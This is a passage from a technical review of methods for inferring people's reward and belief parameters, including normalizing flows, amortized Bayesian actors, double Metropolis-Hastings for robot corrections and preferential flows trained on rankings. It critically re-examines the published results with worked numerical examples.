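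The flow itself probably did not improve the estimates. When Moon and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network that outputs a single estimate, recovery in simulation was about the same for menu search and typing. For pointing, the supplementary material reports that the ordinary network did better, with an R² of 0.65 compared with the flow's 0.38 for motor noise, and 0.77 compared with 0.67 for the clock. The comparison puts the flow at a disadvantage because its estimate was the posterior's peak, while ordinary networks usually learn the posterior mean, which minimizes expected squared error. The mean of the flow's samples might have scored just as well.

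A single guess cannot express uncertainty, which is the reason for using a flow. But Moon and colleagues do not report how often the flow's intervals contained the true values, or whether a conditional Gaussian would have done as well.

### Amortizing the decision instead of the posterior

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, let a network stand in for the person's decision and keep MCMC for the posterior. They use no flow. Their model suits tasks such as throwing a bean bag at a target at distance s. The thrower perceives a noisy distance m and combines it with a prior belief about where targets tend to be. The thrower then aims for a distance a, and the bag lands at r, with some motor noise. The best a minimizes the expected cost, where cost is reward with the sign reversed. One of their cost functions is

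κ · (r − s)² + (1 − κ) · r²

The first term penalizes missing the target and the second penalizes effort, so κ is a genuine reward parameter.

For most cost functions the best a has no formula, so a sampler would have to find it numerically for every trial at every proposed θ. Straub and colleagues instead train a small network to return a, given θ and m. Training minimizes the average cost of the network's own actions, so it needs no solved examples. Once the network supplies a, the rest of the model has known densities that are differentiable in θ, so NUTS, a gradient-based MCMC algorithm, can sample the posterior. Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 samples for a person with 60 trials took 10 seconds. Each new person takes another 10 seconds, but the analyst can change the prior without retraining, provided θ stays within the range that training covered.

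Two of the cost functions have an exact solution for a. For each, Straub and colleagues ran the sampler on 100 simulated data sets, once with the exact solution and once with the network. The table shows the mean squared error of the posterior mean. Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the centre and spread of the thrower's prior belief, and σᵣ is the motor noise.

| Parameter | No effort cost, exact | No effort cost, network | Effort cost, exact | Effort cost, network |
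|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₀ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| σ₀ | 0.00040 | 0.00038 | 0.00036 | 0.00041 |
| σᵣ | 0.00062 | 0.00061 | 0.00049 | 0.00049 |
| κ | – | – | 0.00090 | 0.00897 |

The network loses almost no accuracy, except apparently for κ. The original lists 8.97 × 10⁻⁴ for one method and 8.97 × 10⁻³ for the other, so one exponent is probably a misprint.

Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2023), in *Differentiable user models*, likewise use a neural network to model the person, as a differentiable substitute for a cognitive simulator. They report results comparable to likelihood-free inference, with little enough computation for an assistant to use the model during a menu search.

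### Learning from exact posteriors

Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, train a network on posteriors they have already computed. Their simulated agents face a tree of hidden rewards and can give up one point to reveal a reward before choosing a path. The unknowns are how many steps ahead an agent plans (one, two or three) and how many revealed values it remembers (two or five). The rewards, the points lost per click and the agent's rationality are fixed. Because the likelihood can be computed and there are only six combinations, they can calculate the exact posterior with Bayes' theorem. The network outputs six probabilities and does not use a flow.

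On the most informative tree, the exact posterior favoured the right combination 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the network and 17% for guessing. Moon and colleagues distinguish two sources of such losses: an approximation gap, when the family of distributions cannot match the posterior, and an amortization gap, when one network has to approximate the posterior for every record. Both may contribute here. The network scores planning depth and memory separately, then combines the scores into six probabilities, so it cannot represent every distribution over the six combinations. The reported accuracies do not show how much of the loss a more flexible output would have removed. Accuracy averaged over all the trees rose from 34% to 41% as the number of training examples increased from 240 to 960, still far fewer than the 262,000 simulated people for menu search.

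The study's main goal was to find the most informative experiments, not to estimate the posterior. A separate output of the network, trained to predict how informative a tree is, ranked all four trees correctly. Dubey and colleagues tested only simulated agents.

### What people want and what they believe

In the bean-bag results, adding one unknown reward parameter raised the error in μ₀ from 0.10 to 0.74, even with the exact solution. The reason is that reward and belief can have the same effect on behaviour. For the cost function with effort, Straub and colleagues derive the best action as

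a = κ · μ₀^λ · m^(1−λ) · c

where λ = σ² / (σ² + σ₀²) is the influence of the prior belief, σ is the perceptual noise and c depends only on the noise levels and σ₀. The two unknowns κ and μ₀ enter only through the product κ · μ₀^λ.

Two throwers, Anna and Ben, both have σ = σ₀, so λ = ½. Anna does not mind effort (κ = 1) and expects targets at about 2 metres. Ben does mind effort (κ = 0.8) and expects them at about 3.1 metres. Since 1 × √2 and 0.8 × √3.125 are both about 1.41, they throw alike at every target, however many throws one records. A coach should tell Anna where the targets are and give Ben a lighter bag, but cannot tell from the throws who needs which kind of help. The likelihood is constant along a curved ridge in κ and μ₀. A flow or a set of MCMC samples could represent that ridge, but neither can narrow the range of κ and μ₀ along it.

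The ridge also suggests which number in the table is the misprint. A squared error of 0.74 square metres corresponds to an error of about 0.86 metres, a quarter of a typical μ₀. If the product is nearly fixed and λ is about ½, κ must be off by roughly an eighth, or 0.09, which gives a squared error of 0.008. This is close to the larger value, so the smaller one is probably the misprint, and the network probably did as well as the exact solution.

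Changing the experiment can distinguish the two throwers. If dim light doubles the perceptual noise, λ rises to 0.8 and Ben throws 14% further than Anna, because both now rely more on what they expect. Straub and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where 45 trials at each of two noise levels let them estimate both κ and μ₀ with good precision, while 90 trials at a single level left wider and more strongly correlated posteriors. *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice of experiment by learning from simulated users which pointing tasks yield the most useful data.

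Another solution is to fix some of the unknowns in advance and infer the rest. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) infer the costs behind human movements with an approximate Gaussian likelihood and no flow. They take the person's noise and the dynamics of the movement as given, because researchers often have accurate models of both. Moon and colleagues instead fix the reward and infer abilities.

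Fixing one assumption, such as the cost function, can distort the rest of the posterior. Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to data from people who threw bean bags, slid a virtual puck or reproduced a force. For one participant in the force task, the inferred prior belief depended heavily on the cost function. The data favoured a cost with an effort term for this person, but for a participant in the puck task the data could not distinguish the cost functions at all.

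### When people differ from the simulator

Sometimes no value of θ makes a simulator behave like the person. In the typing task, the simulated and real numbers of backspaces per trial differed by 2.1 on average when the parameters were fitted to each individual, compared with 0.8 when they were taken from the literature. Moon and colleagues found this mismatch by simulating again with the fitted parameters. They suggest that the simulator links some features of behaviour that are not linked in the same way in real typists, so a fit that matches typing speed better can match corrections worse. The flow's posterior alone does not reveal such a mismatch, whereas ABC measures the distance between simulated and real behaviour as part of its search.

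Moon and colleagues also tested milder departures from the training conditions. When they trained the pointing network on one half of the range of target sizes and speeds and tested it on the other, R² for motor noise fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while R² for visual noise stayed at 0.93. Changing the prior lowered R² more. For simulated typists drawn from a prior based on the literature, R² for the speed–accuracy bias was 0.71 if the network had trained on that prior and 0.10 if it had trained on a uniform one. The simulator's mechanism was correct in all these tests, and Moon and colleagues leave open how the network performs when the mechanism is wrong.

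A simulator with the wrong mechanism can still fit the data well. Suppose the designer of a bean-bag simulator leaves out effort, which amounts to setting κ = 1. Given Ben's throws, a perfectly trained flow would centre its posterior for his expected target distance near 2 metres, when he really expects 3.1. With the distance set to 2 metres, the simulator would reproduce his throws exactly, so simulating again would not reveal the error, and more throws under the same conditions would only narrow the posterior around 2 metres.

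## Robot demonstrations and corrections: sampling when Z(θ) is intractable

A bean-bag throw can be described by one distance, but a person who guides a robot's arm across a table produces an entire trajectory, which makes Z(θ) intractable. Hoegerman and Losey infer reward parameters in this setting by sampling, without a flow, and test the method on both real and simulated people. Their results concern human reward directly, and a flow for robot teaching would need to do at least as well.

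### Three substitutes for Z(θ)

Earlier work on robots either ignores Z(θ), estimates it from random trajectories, or replaces it with a maximum.

Ignoring Z(θ) means setting it to 1, the mistake that reversed the conclusion in the cup example. This is harmless only if Z(θ) is the same for every θ, and Hoegerman and Losey try to establish when that happens. They consider rewards of the form R(ξ, θ) = θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) adds up the features along the trajectory ξ and θ has length 1. They claim that Z(θ) is constant if and only if the feature vectors form a sphere centred at zero.

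Neither half of the claim holds as stated. The proof shows that every value of the reward under one θ also occurs under another, but Z(θ) also depends on how many trajectories produce each value. Suppose there are two features, β = 1, and the feature vectors form a circle of radius 1, with three quarters of the trajectories spread evenly over the right half and one quarter over the left. Z(θ) is then 1.78 times as large when θ points right as when it points left, and leaving it out after three demonstrations distorts the odds between those two rewards by a factor of 5.6. Conversely, if the trajectories fill a disc evenly, Z(θ) is the same for every direction of θ, although the feature vectors have many different lengths. Z(θ) is the same for every direction of θ at every β if and only if the trajectories are spread over feature space in the same way in every direction. The practical warning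 still applies, because features such as distance and height are never negative, so the feature vectors all lie in one corner of the space and Z(θ) varies with θ.

The second substitute is an average over N trajectories drawn uniformly at random:

Z_mean(θ) = (1/N) · Σ exp(β · R(ξⱼ, θ))

The sample average differs from Z(θ) by a factor of the trajectory space's volume, which is the same for every θ and cancels. The average converges as N grows, but at high β a few near-best trajectories contribute most of the integral. In the cup example with β = 5, nearly two thirds of Z(0) comes from angles below 0.04 radians, and ten random angles all miss that range 77% of the time. Such misses are far more likely when trajectories have dozens of coordinates.

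The third substitute uses only the best trajectory:

Z_max(θ) = max exp(β · R(ξ, θ))

Hoegerman and Losey argue that the maximum's error approaches zero as β approaches infinity, and that random averages cannot be more accurate in that limit. In the cup example, averaging ten samples was more accurate at low β, while the maximum was more accurate at high β.

Their proof, however, replaces the continuum of trajectories with a finite list, in which the best trajectory outweighs all the others once β is large enough. In a continuum, near-best trajectories always surround the best one, and how much they contribute depends on how steeply the reward falls away. It falls five times as steeply for the horizontal cup (θ = 0) as for the vertical one (θ = π/2), so at high β using the maximum gives a ratio Z(0) / Z(π/2) that is wrong by a factor of five, and raising β further doesn't fix it. For most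 demonstrated angles this doesn't matter, because the evidence for one of the two rewards becomes overwhelming anyway. But if the person shows an angle of 15 degrees, the correct probability of the horizontal cup approaches 5/6, while the maximum gives 1/2. Each further demonstration multiplies the error in the odds by five, so after three demonstrations the odds are wrong by a factor of 125.

### Cancelling Z(θ) with simulated behaviour

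A Metropolis-Hastings sampler needs only the ratio Z(θ) / Z(θ′), where θ′ is the proposed value. Suppose that w is a trajectory drawn from the behaviour model at θ′. The quantity

exp(β · (R(w, θ) − R(w, θ′)))

is then equal to Z(θ) / Z(θ′) on average. The exchange algorithm, which *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* introduced, puts this one-sample estimate straight into the acceptance probability. Noise in an acceptance probability usually distorts the result, but this particular noise does not. In the long run, the chain moves from θ to θ′ by way of any given w as often as it moves back by way of the same w, so it still converges to the exact posterior. The cost is a number of extra rejections, which become rare as the proposed steps shrink.

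*On the Theoretical Properties of the Exchange Algorithm* (Wang, 2020) gives conditions under which the chain converges at a geometric rate, and proves a central limit theorem for it. However, *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014) warns that exchange chains may mix poorly (explore the posterior slowly) in models of images and networks.

The guarantee holds only if the simulated behaviour is an exact draw from the model and there is as much of it as there is real behaviour, so K demonstrations require K independent simulated ones. Exact draws are rarely available, so double Metropolis-Hastings, which Faming Liang published in 2010, uses the last state of a second, finite Markov chain that runs inside each step of the first. Hoegerman and Losey adapt it to K independent demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_K as follows.

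1. From the current θ, propose a nearby θ′.
2. Pick one of the demonstrations at random and run the inner chain from it. Each inner step perturbs the current trajectory ξ to a nearby ξ*, and accepts the change with probability min{1, exp(β · (R(ξ*, θ′) − R(ξ, θ′)))}. The trajectory at the end is the auxiliary trajectory ξ′.
3. Compute a = [P(θ′) / P(θ)] · exp(β · Σ (R(ξᵢ, θ′) − R(ξᵢ, θ))) · exp(K · β · (R(ξ′, θ) − R(ξ′, θ′))).
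4. Move to θ′ with probability min{1, a}, and otherwise stay at θ.

The middle factor in step 3 compares how well θ′ and θ explain the demonstrations. The last factor replaces (Z(θ) / Z(θ′))ᴷ. In the cup example, the method took 20% longer than averaging or maximizing for the same number of outer steps.

### One auxiliary trajectory, counted K times

Step 3 raises the estimate from a single trajectory to the power K, whereas the exchange algorithm would multiply K independent estimates. The two are identical for one demonstration, but with more than one, the Kth power is too large on average because the mean of a Kth power is at least the Kth power of the mean.

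In the cup example, suppose that the person demonstrates a horizontal cup three times, β = 1, and the inner sampler is perfect. Each step proposes switching to the other of the two rewards. The printed rule always accepts a move from the vertical cup to the horizontal one, and accepts the reverse move about 1 time in 65. The chain therefore settles at odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the horizontal cup, while the exact posterior gives nearly 7,000 to 1. Three separate auxiliary trajectories would restore the exact odds. With the single trajectory, the odds grow only in proportion to the number of demonstrations, reaching about 680 to 1 after thirty, whereas the exact odds multiply by 19 with each demonstration.

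When θ varies continuously, small steps reduce the error. Over a short distance, the auxiliary factor is almost linear in the change of reward, so reusing a trajectory adds noise but barely shifts the average. Running the inner sampler K times is safer, but with three demonstrations it triples the sampler's compute.

A short inner chain adds another error, because double Metropolis-Hastings satisfies detailed balance only if the inner chain is infinitely long (*Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions*, 2017). Stopping the chain early tends to discard evidence. In the extreme case of one demonstration and no inner steps, ξ′ is the demonstration itself, so the last two factors of step 3 cancel and the sampler returns the prior.

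How long the inner chain must be depends on the model. Haran, Kang and Park (2026), in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, tested inner chains of different lengths with a diagnostic designed for inexact samplers. They caution that ordinary convergence checks are no use here, since a chain may converge to the wrong distribution. For a simulated four-colour image of 30 by 30 pixels, the samples passed once the inner chain reached 100 updates. For a network of marriages between 16 Florentine families, three updates were enough.

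### Three hundred simulated teachers

Hoegerman and Losey first compared the four treatments on simulated people. In *Push*, the reward trades off how far the robot pushes a box and how far its arm travels. In *Close*, it trades off the angle of a door and the arm's height above the table, and in *Pour*, the tilt of a coffee cup and the length of the motion. For each task, they drew 100 values of θ uniformly at random and generated three independent demonstrations per person from the noisily rational model. They did this for both noisy (β = 5) and consistent (β = 25) people. Below β = 5, the simulated people acted almost at random, and above β = 25, they always chose the best trajectory.

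Error was the distance between the true θ and the mean of the robot's samples. Double Metropolis-Hastings had the lowest average error in all three tasks at both levels of β, and ignoring Z(θ) had the highest. For *Push* at β = 5, the t statistics for the improvement from double Metropolis-Hastings were 7.8 over ignoring Z(θ), 3.7 over the maximum and 3.0 over random averaging. With 100 people, a t of 3.0 means the improvement averaged 0.3 times its standard deviation across people, so the gain over random averaging was statistically significant but modest.

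When the true θ comes from the prior and the behaviour model is correct, the exact posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate. Any other estimate's expected squared error is higher by its expected squared distance from that mean. A lower error therefore indicates, at least roughly, that a method came closer to the exact posterior mean. The match is not exact because the study averages distances, not squared distances.

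An accurate posterior mean is weak evidence about the rest of the posterior. If the exact posterior is symmetric, a sampler that makes it twice as wide still returns the right mean, and reusing the trajectory produced this kind of excess width in the cup example. Counting how often the samples' 90% intervals contained the true θ in the simulations could have tested for this with almost no extra computation. Because there are only two reward weights, simulating a large batch of trajectories at each point on a fine grid would also give a nearly exact posterior for comparison.

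### Ten people correcting a robot

In the user study, ten people from Virginia Tech corrected a real robot arm by pushing it from its initial trajectory towards a better one. Eight of them had interacted with robots before. The tasks were *Push* (now with three features), *Press* (pressing a button and reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle) and *Reach* (offering someone coffee and then moving away). Each participant taught three different values of θ for every task.

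Hoegerman and Losey assigned the values of θ and showed participants the ideal motion for each, then measured how well the robot recovered θ. This gave them a correct answer to score against, which they would not have had if participants had taught their own preferences. But the study tests how people communicate an objective that someone else has set, and real teachers may be less certain of what they want.

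Corrections also raise a question that separate demonstrations do not. Someone who has just lifted the arm away from an obstacle may leave a crooked approach to the button for the next push. If the robot treats the result as an independent demonstration, it takes the crooked approach as evidence of what the person likes. Hoegerman and Losey therefore also tried a model of the whole sequence, in which the total reward is

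Σ (R(ξᵢ, θ) − ‖ξᵢ − ξᵢ₋₁‖²)

with the sum running from the second trajectory to the last. The squared distance makes large changes costly, so a person who fixes one thing at a time is no longer behaving strangely. The normalizing function now runs over all possible sequences of corrections, a much larger space. In exchange, one auxiliary sequence contains as many trajectories as the real one, so the sequence model avoids the mismatch in step 3.

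The sequence model had lower error than the independent model however the robot handled Z(θ). Hoegerman and Losey report F(1, 29) = 10.1 with p < .001, but that F corresponds to a p of about .0035. The 29 degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis treated ten people on three tasks as 30 separate cases, which overstates the independent evidence.

Within the sequence model, double Metropolis-Hastings had lower error than each of the alternatives (p < .001). It also had lower regret, which is the reward lost when the robot follows the best trajectory for its estimate of θ instead of the ideal trajectory. Regret matters more to the person the robot serves, because some errors in θ don't change the robot's motion. Both measures use a single estimate of θ, so the user study doesn't test the robot's uncertainty either.

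### What a flow would need

When a flow is trained with the ELBO, one exact trajectory per θ gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log Z(θ). Multiplying this estimate by K would make training noisier without biasing it, because the estimate enters the gradient linearly. The same shortcut distorts double Metropolis-Hastings, which puts the estimate inside an exponential. The robot's simulator need not be differentiable, since training differentiates the reward only with respect to θ, not the motion.

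A finite inner chain is still a problem. If it starts at a randomly chosen demonstration and stops immediately, the simulated term cancels the real one on average, and the flow learns the prior, just as the sampler would return the prior. The flow may also need more chains than the sampler. Training for 10,000 steps with 16 values of θ per step would take 160,000 inner chains, while a sampler that runs 10,000 steps with three simulated trajectories per step would take 30,000. However, a flow can run all the chains in a training step in parallel, while a sampler must finish each step before starting the next.

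Neural posterior estimation would generate complete sets of demonstrations for many values of θ before anyone teaches the robot. With no human demonstration to start from, the inner chains would need longer to reach typical behaviour. The network could be small when the reward is linear in the features and the demonstrations are independent, because the posterior then depends on the demonstrations only through K and the sum of their feature vectors. For the simulated *Push* task, the network would take three numbers as input and output a distribution over two weights. The same network could serve every person who teaches the task. However, moving the box or the obstacle changes the possible trajectories, so the network would need either the layout as a further input or retraining.

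Even a perfectly trained flow may improve little on a Gaussian approximation in these tasks. With a linear reward and a Gaussian prior, the posterior has a single peak because log Z(θ) is convex in θ. This also holds for the sequence model, because its distance penalty does not involve θ. The posterior over language-model users' weights on fixed reward functions has a single peak too. A flow could still capture skewness that a Gaussian would miss.

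A simpler method is also possible when there are few weights. Haran and colleagues test a method that estimates the normalizing function at selected values of θ and interpolates between them. For the four-colour image, which has one parameter, 20 values were enough, and the computation took 2.4 minutes. A robot task with two to four weights would need more values, but interpolation would still give a smooth approximation of log Z(θ). One could use this approximation to train a flow with the ELBO without further simulation, or use it just as easily in an ordinary MCMC sampler.

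Flows could also generate trajectories instead of rewards. Papamakarios and colleagues describe flows as proposal distributions for importance sampling, which could estimate Z(θ), and for rejection sampling. Rejection sampling would supply the exact trajectory samples that the exchange algorithm and the ELBO gradient both need. It requires a known upper bound on the ratio of exp(β · R(ξ, θ)) to the flow's density, and if the bound is loose, it rejects nearly every proposed trajectory.

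### Attempts on network models

Statisticians have tried neural posterior estimation on exponential random graph models, which are mathematically close to the robot problem. These models describe networks of friendships, marriages or brain connections. The probability of a network x is exp(θ · S(x)) / Z(θ), where S(x) counts features such as links and shared neighbours. The noisily rational model with a linear reward has the same form, but there x is a trajectory that a person chooses. In the network model, Z(θ) sums over every possible network, so the posterior over θ is doubly intractable.

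Fan and White (2025), in *Neural Posterior Estimation on Exponential Random Graph Models*, evaluate the bias and implementation difficulties of neural posterior estimation for these models. They note that the usual Bayesian method simulates an auxiliary network at every step and does not scale to large applications. *A Scalable Exponential Random Graph Model* (2025) applies neural posterior estimation to models of groups of networks, which researchers have used to study how brain connectivity changes with age. It trains a neural network to estimate a conditional density, for which a conditional flow is a common choice. Neural posterior estimation can place probability on parameter values that the prior excludes, and its intervals can contain the true values less often than their nominal rate. Both weaknesses are general and would also be a concern in a robot version.

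The nearest evidence on the ELBO comes from Gaussian approximations. Haran and colleagues carefully tuned Tan and Friel's variational method on the Florentine marriage data and applied their diagnostic to the result. In one dimension, the diagnostic uses the fact that the squared slope and the second derivative of the log posterior sum to zero on average over draws from the exact posterior. For this two-parameter model, a value above 11.34 is a failure. The Gaussian scored 956, while double Metropolis-Hastings passed in 1.6 minutes.

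The score exaggerates the gap because it grows in proportion to the number of independent draws, and Haran and colleagues used 100,000. With 1,000 draws, the same Gaussian would have scored about 12.5 and barely failed. Their plots are more informative. Double Metropolis-Hastings and a sampler that learns the normalizing function as it runs agree on how the two parameters vary together, but the variational method gets this relationship wrong. A Gaussian can represent a straight-line relationship, so a flow would have an advantage only if the true relationship is curved. If poor gradient estimates caused the failure, a flow trained on the same estimates would have the same problem.

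The diagnostic requires only draws from the approximate posterior and simulated data, so one could use it to compare a flow with double Metropolis-Hastings on the robot tasks. With two to four reward weights, there are between three and ten quantities to check. A questionnaire model with 78 parameters has 3,081, and Haran and colleagues found the diagnostic impractical for it. They chose the length of that model's inner chain by a rule of thumb, using ten updates for each of the 316 respondents.

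## Learning a person's belief or utility directly as a flow

For the robot, a flow would describe a distribution over two or three reward weights. A flow can also describe a distribution over outcomes. Its density p(x) then represents how probable or how desirable a person finds outcome x, and log p(x) serves as the person's utility. Training such a flow on comparisons or rankings yields one best-fitting utility function, not a posterior over rewards, because the flow's weights φ replace the reward parameters θ and training returns a single value for φ. A broad density means that the person rates many outcomes about equally, however many rankings the learner has seen.

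The experiments use simulated experts and one language model. They are evidence about flows in general, and only indirectly about human reward.

### Utility as a log density

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that ordinary reward learning already estimates a density. Suppose a person has an implicit preference distribution p over outcomes and prefers x to x′ with probability p(x) / (p(x) + p(x′)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 and reward log p(x). Given unlimited comparisons covering every pair of outcomes, the best-fitting reward equals log p(x) plus a constant. The researchers also ran a simulation with a two-peaked p on a line, training a small network on 32,768 comparisons. The exponential of the network's reward, once normalized, closely matched p.

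The same choice rule also makes it possible to sample from p without fitting a function. Dumoulin and colleagues describe how psychologists have put people inside an MCMC algorithm, where the person decides at each step whether to keep the current outcome or accept the proposed one. If the person follows the rule, the chain converges to p, but every step requires a human judgement.

### The winner among k options

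Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, train a flow on rankings and know of no earlier attempt. Their model adds random noise to the log density of each option,

U(x) = log p(x) + W(x)

and the person picks the option with the highest U. The noise W follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, independently for each option. For two options with p(x) ≥ p(x′), this gives

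P(x preferred to x′) = 1 − ½ · (p(x′) / p(x))^β

At β = 1, if one of two outcomes is twice as probable as the other, the person picks it 75% of the time, compared with 67% under Bradley-Terry. A ranking is a series of such choices, in which the person picks the best remaining option each time.

Now let an analyst draw k candidates from a density λ and ask for the favourite. As k grows, the density of the winner approaches

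λ(x) · p(x)^β / ∫ λ(x′) · p(x′)^β dx′

This happens because, among n candidates close to x, the largest noise term is about log(n) / β plus a Gumbel-distributed random term. The probability that the favourite comes from a given neighbourhood therefore follows a logit model, and it increases with the number of candidates there. If λ is uniform, the limit is the noisily rational model with reward log p(x). At β = 1 this model is p itself, so asking a person for their favourite among infinitely many random alternatives amounts to drawing a sample from their density. The normalizing function is then ∫ p(x) dx, which equals 1 for every setting of the flow's weights.

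With few options, the winners are more spread out than p. Suppose outcomes fall into two regions of equal size, A and B, and the person's density places 90% of its mass in A and 10% in B, spread evenly within each region. With uniform candidates and β = 1, the winner lies in A 72% of the time for k = 2 and 88% for k = 5.

### Unknown scale and stray probability

Noiseless rankings cannot identify p because they give only the order of the outcomes. Squaring a density and renormalizing it leaves every ranking unchanged, but it reduces the standard deviation of a normal distribution by 29%. Noisy rankings can identify p only if the analyst knows β, because a change in β can again be offset by a change in the scale of the reward. Mikkola and colleagues set β to 1 in the likelihood throughout, and the width of the fitted density depends on that assumption.

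A flexible flow trained on few rankings also tends to fail, either by collapsing its probability mass into a narrow region, a form of overfitting, or by letting it diverge far from any plausible outcome. The likelihood cannot prevent divergence because it depends only on ratios between the densities of the offered candidates. If the flow divides its density by 100 everywhere that candidates occur, no choice probability changes, and the other 99% of the mass can go anywhere.

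The remedy is a functional prior, which applies to the values of the log density instead of the flow's weights. Training maximizes

Σ log P(ranking i | φ) + Σ log p_φ(winner i)

where the second sum comes from the prior. It is the usual objective for fitting a flow to samples, with the winners in the role of samples from p. Dividing the density by 100 now costs 4.6 log units per ranking. Collapse onto a few winners becomes costly too, because it lowers the density at the others. A separate spike on every winner would still raise the sum, so the formal prior also puts a bound on the log density.

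Winners are samples from p only in the limit of many uniform candidates at β = 1. More data do not remove the resulting bias, because the prior gains a term with every ranking. In the two-region example, this objective would place about 77% of the mass in A instead of 90%, even with unlimited pairwise comparisons. With five options per question, the bias is much smaller because 88% of the winners already fall in A.

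### Tests on known densities

In most tests, Mikkola and colleagues simulated experts who followed the choice model exactly and ranked five candidates at a time. These tests used 100 rankings per dimension, so 200 for a two-dimensional target and 2,000 for a twenty-dimensional one. The flow used coupling layers in two dimensions and spline layers in higher dimensions. The baseline, trained with the same objective, gave each coordinate an independent normal distribution.

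The table shows two errors, averaged over 20 runs. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability mass must travel to turn the estimate into the target. The marginal error compares the distributions of single coordinates and ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

| Target | Dimensions | Wasserstein, normals | Wasserstein, flow | Marginal error, normals | Marginal error, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
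| Crescent | 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Correlated Gaussian | 6 | 1.74 | 1.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Two crossed Gaussians | 10 | 7.31 | 2.60 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Two crossed Gaussians | 20 | 11.07 | 4.55 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Funnel | 10 | 5.13 | 3.92 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Abalone measurements | 7 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The flow does better than independent normals in every comparison except on the marginals of the abalone data, a set of measurements of shellfish. But independent normals are a weak baseline because they cannot represent correlations. A single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix could match the second target exactly, so the flow's advantage there is little evidence that its flexibility helps. The crescent is a fairer test because no Gaussian can represent a curved shape, and the flow cut the Wasserstein distance there by 44%. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that their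 targets mostly have a single peak.

Longer rankings made the estimate much more accurate. With 100 questions about the crescent, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.70 for pairs to 0.17 for rankings of five and 0.11 for rankings of ten. Part of this gain comes from having more data, since a ranking of ten gives the order of 45 pairs. But increasing the number of rankings of five from 100 to 1,000 raised the distance from 0.17 to 0.23. The estimate had the right shape but was too wide, which Mikkola and colleagues attribute to the functional prior. The two-region calculation errs in the same direction.

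### A language model as the expert

In an experiment meant to imitate a real elicitation, Claude 3 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, ranked invented Californian census districts from most to least likely. Each of the 220 questions listed five districts, each described by eight numbers such as median income and average rooms per household. Because Haiku ranked the districts by likelihood rather than desirability, the result is a belief, not a reward.

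This experiment also shows what the functional prior contributes. The table compares the means of the fitted densities with those of the census data, which the language model did not see. (The published table appears to swap the labels of the two fits, but its caption and the accompanying text make the right order clear.)

| Average | Census data | Flow with prior | Flow without prior |
|---|---|---|---|
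| Rooms per household | 5.43 | 6.28 | 125.18 |
| People per household | 3.07 | 3.37 | 1,290 |
| Population of a district | 1,425 | 2,869 | 22,984 |

Without the prior, the probability mass diverged to households of over a thousand people. The fit with the prior is plausible, but comparing it with the census cannot show how well it captures the language model's own beliefs. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the fitted mean population is twice the average of 1,425.5 inhabitants per district stated in the prompt. The candidates came from a wide uniform range, so an estimate that is too spread out would have too high a mean.

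### Correcting the winners point by point

The successor paper, *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025), replaces both the flow and the functional prior. Its method needs only pairwise comparisons and corrects for the difference between the winners' density p_w and the person's density p.

The correction works on gradients of log densities, which statisticians call scores. Let P be the Bradley-Terry probability that x beats a given alternative. With uniform candidates, p_w(x) is proportional to the average of P over all alternatives. The gradient of P with respect to x is β · P(1 − P) · ∇log p(x), and so

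∇log p(x) = τ(x) · ∇log p_w(x), with τ(x) = average of P / (β · average of P(1 − P))

At β = 1, τ is 20 if x beats every alternative with probability 0.95, and about 1.05 if that probability is 0.05. Near the peaks of p, x wins almost every comparison, so p_w is nearly flat and its gradient must be increased a lot there, but hardly at all in the valleys.

The method trains a diffusion model on winners and losers to learn ∇log p_w. Diffusion models generate samples by removing noise in steps. A second network, in effect an ordinary reward model, learns log p up to a constant and provides the probabilities for τ. A sampler then follows the corrected gradients, adding some random noise, to draw outcomes from p.

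Mikkola and colleagues compared this method with the flow on simulated Bradley-Terry experts, using 1,000 comparisons per dimension and ten runs. They also tried the best constant value of τ.

| Target | Dimensions | Wasserstein, flow | Wasserstein, constant τ | Wasserstein, full τ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent | 2 | 1.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Two crescents | 2 | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
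| Gaussian | 4 | 6.12 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| Four Gaussians | 4 | 3.75 | 1.23 | 1.09 |
| Two crossed Gaussians | 6 | 2.25 | 1.55 | 1.28 |
| Four Gaussians | 10 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Gaussian | 16 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The advantage is large in two and four dimensions and small in ten and sixteen. For the four Gaussians in ten dimensions, the full correction had a higher marginal error than the flow (0.26 versus 0.19) because it sometimes overestimated τ and made the density too narrow.

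These results do not show that flows are worse at representing such densities. The flow ran on pairs, where its prior is most misleading, with settings taken from the closest experiment in the earlier work. On the ring, it put too many samples in the empty centre, where the winners' density is also moderately high. Training a flow with the same correction for τ would have separated the effect of the model from that of the objective, but Mikkola and colleagues did not do this.

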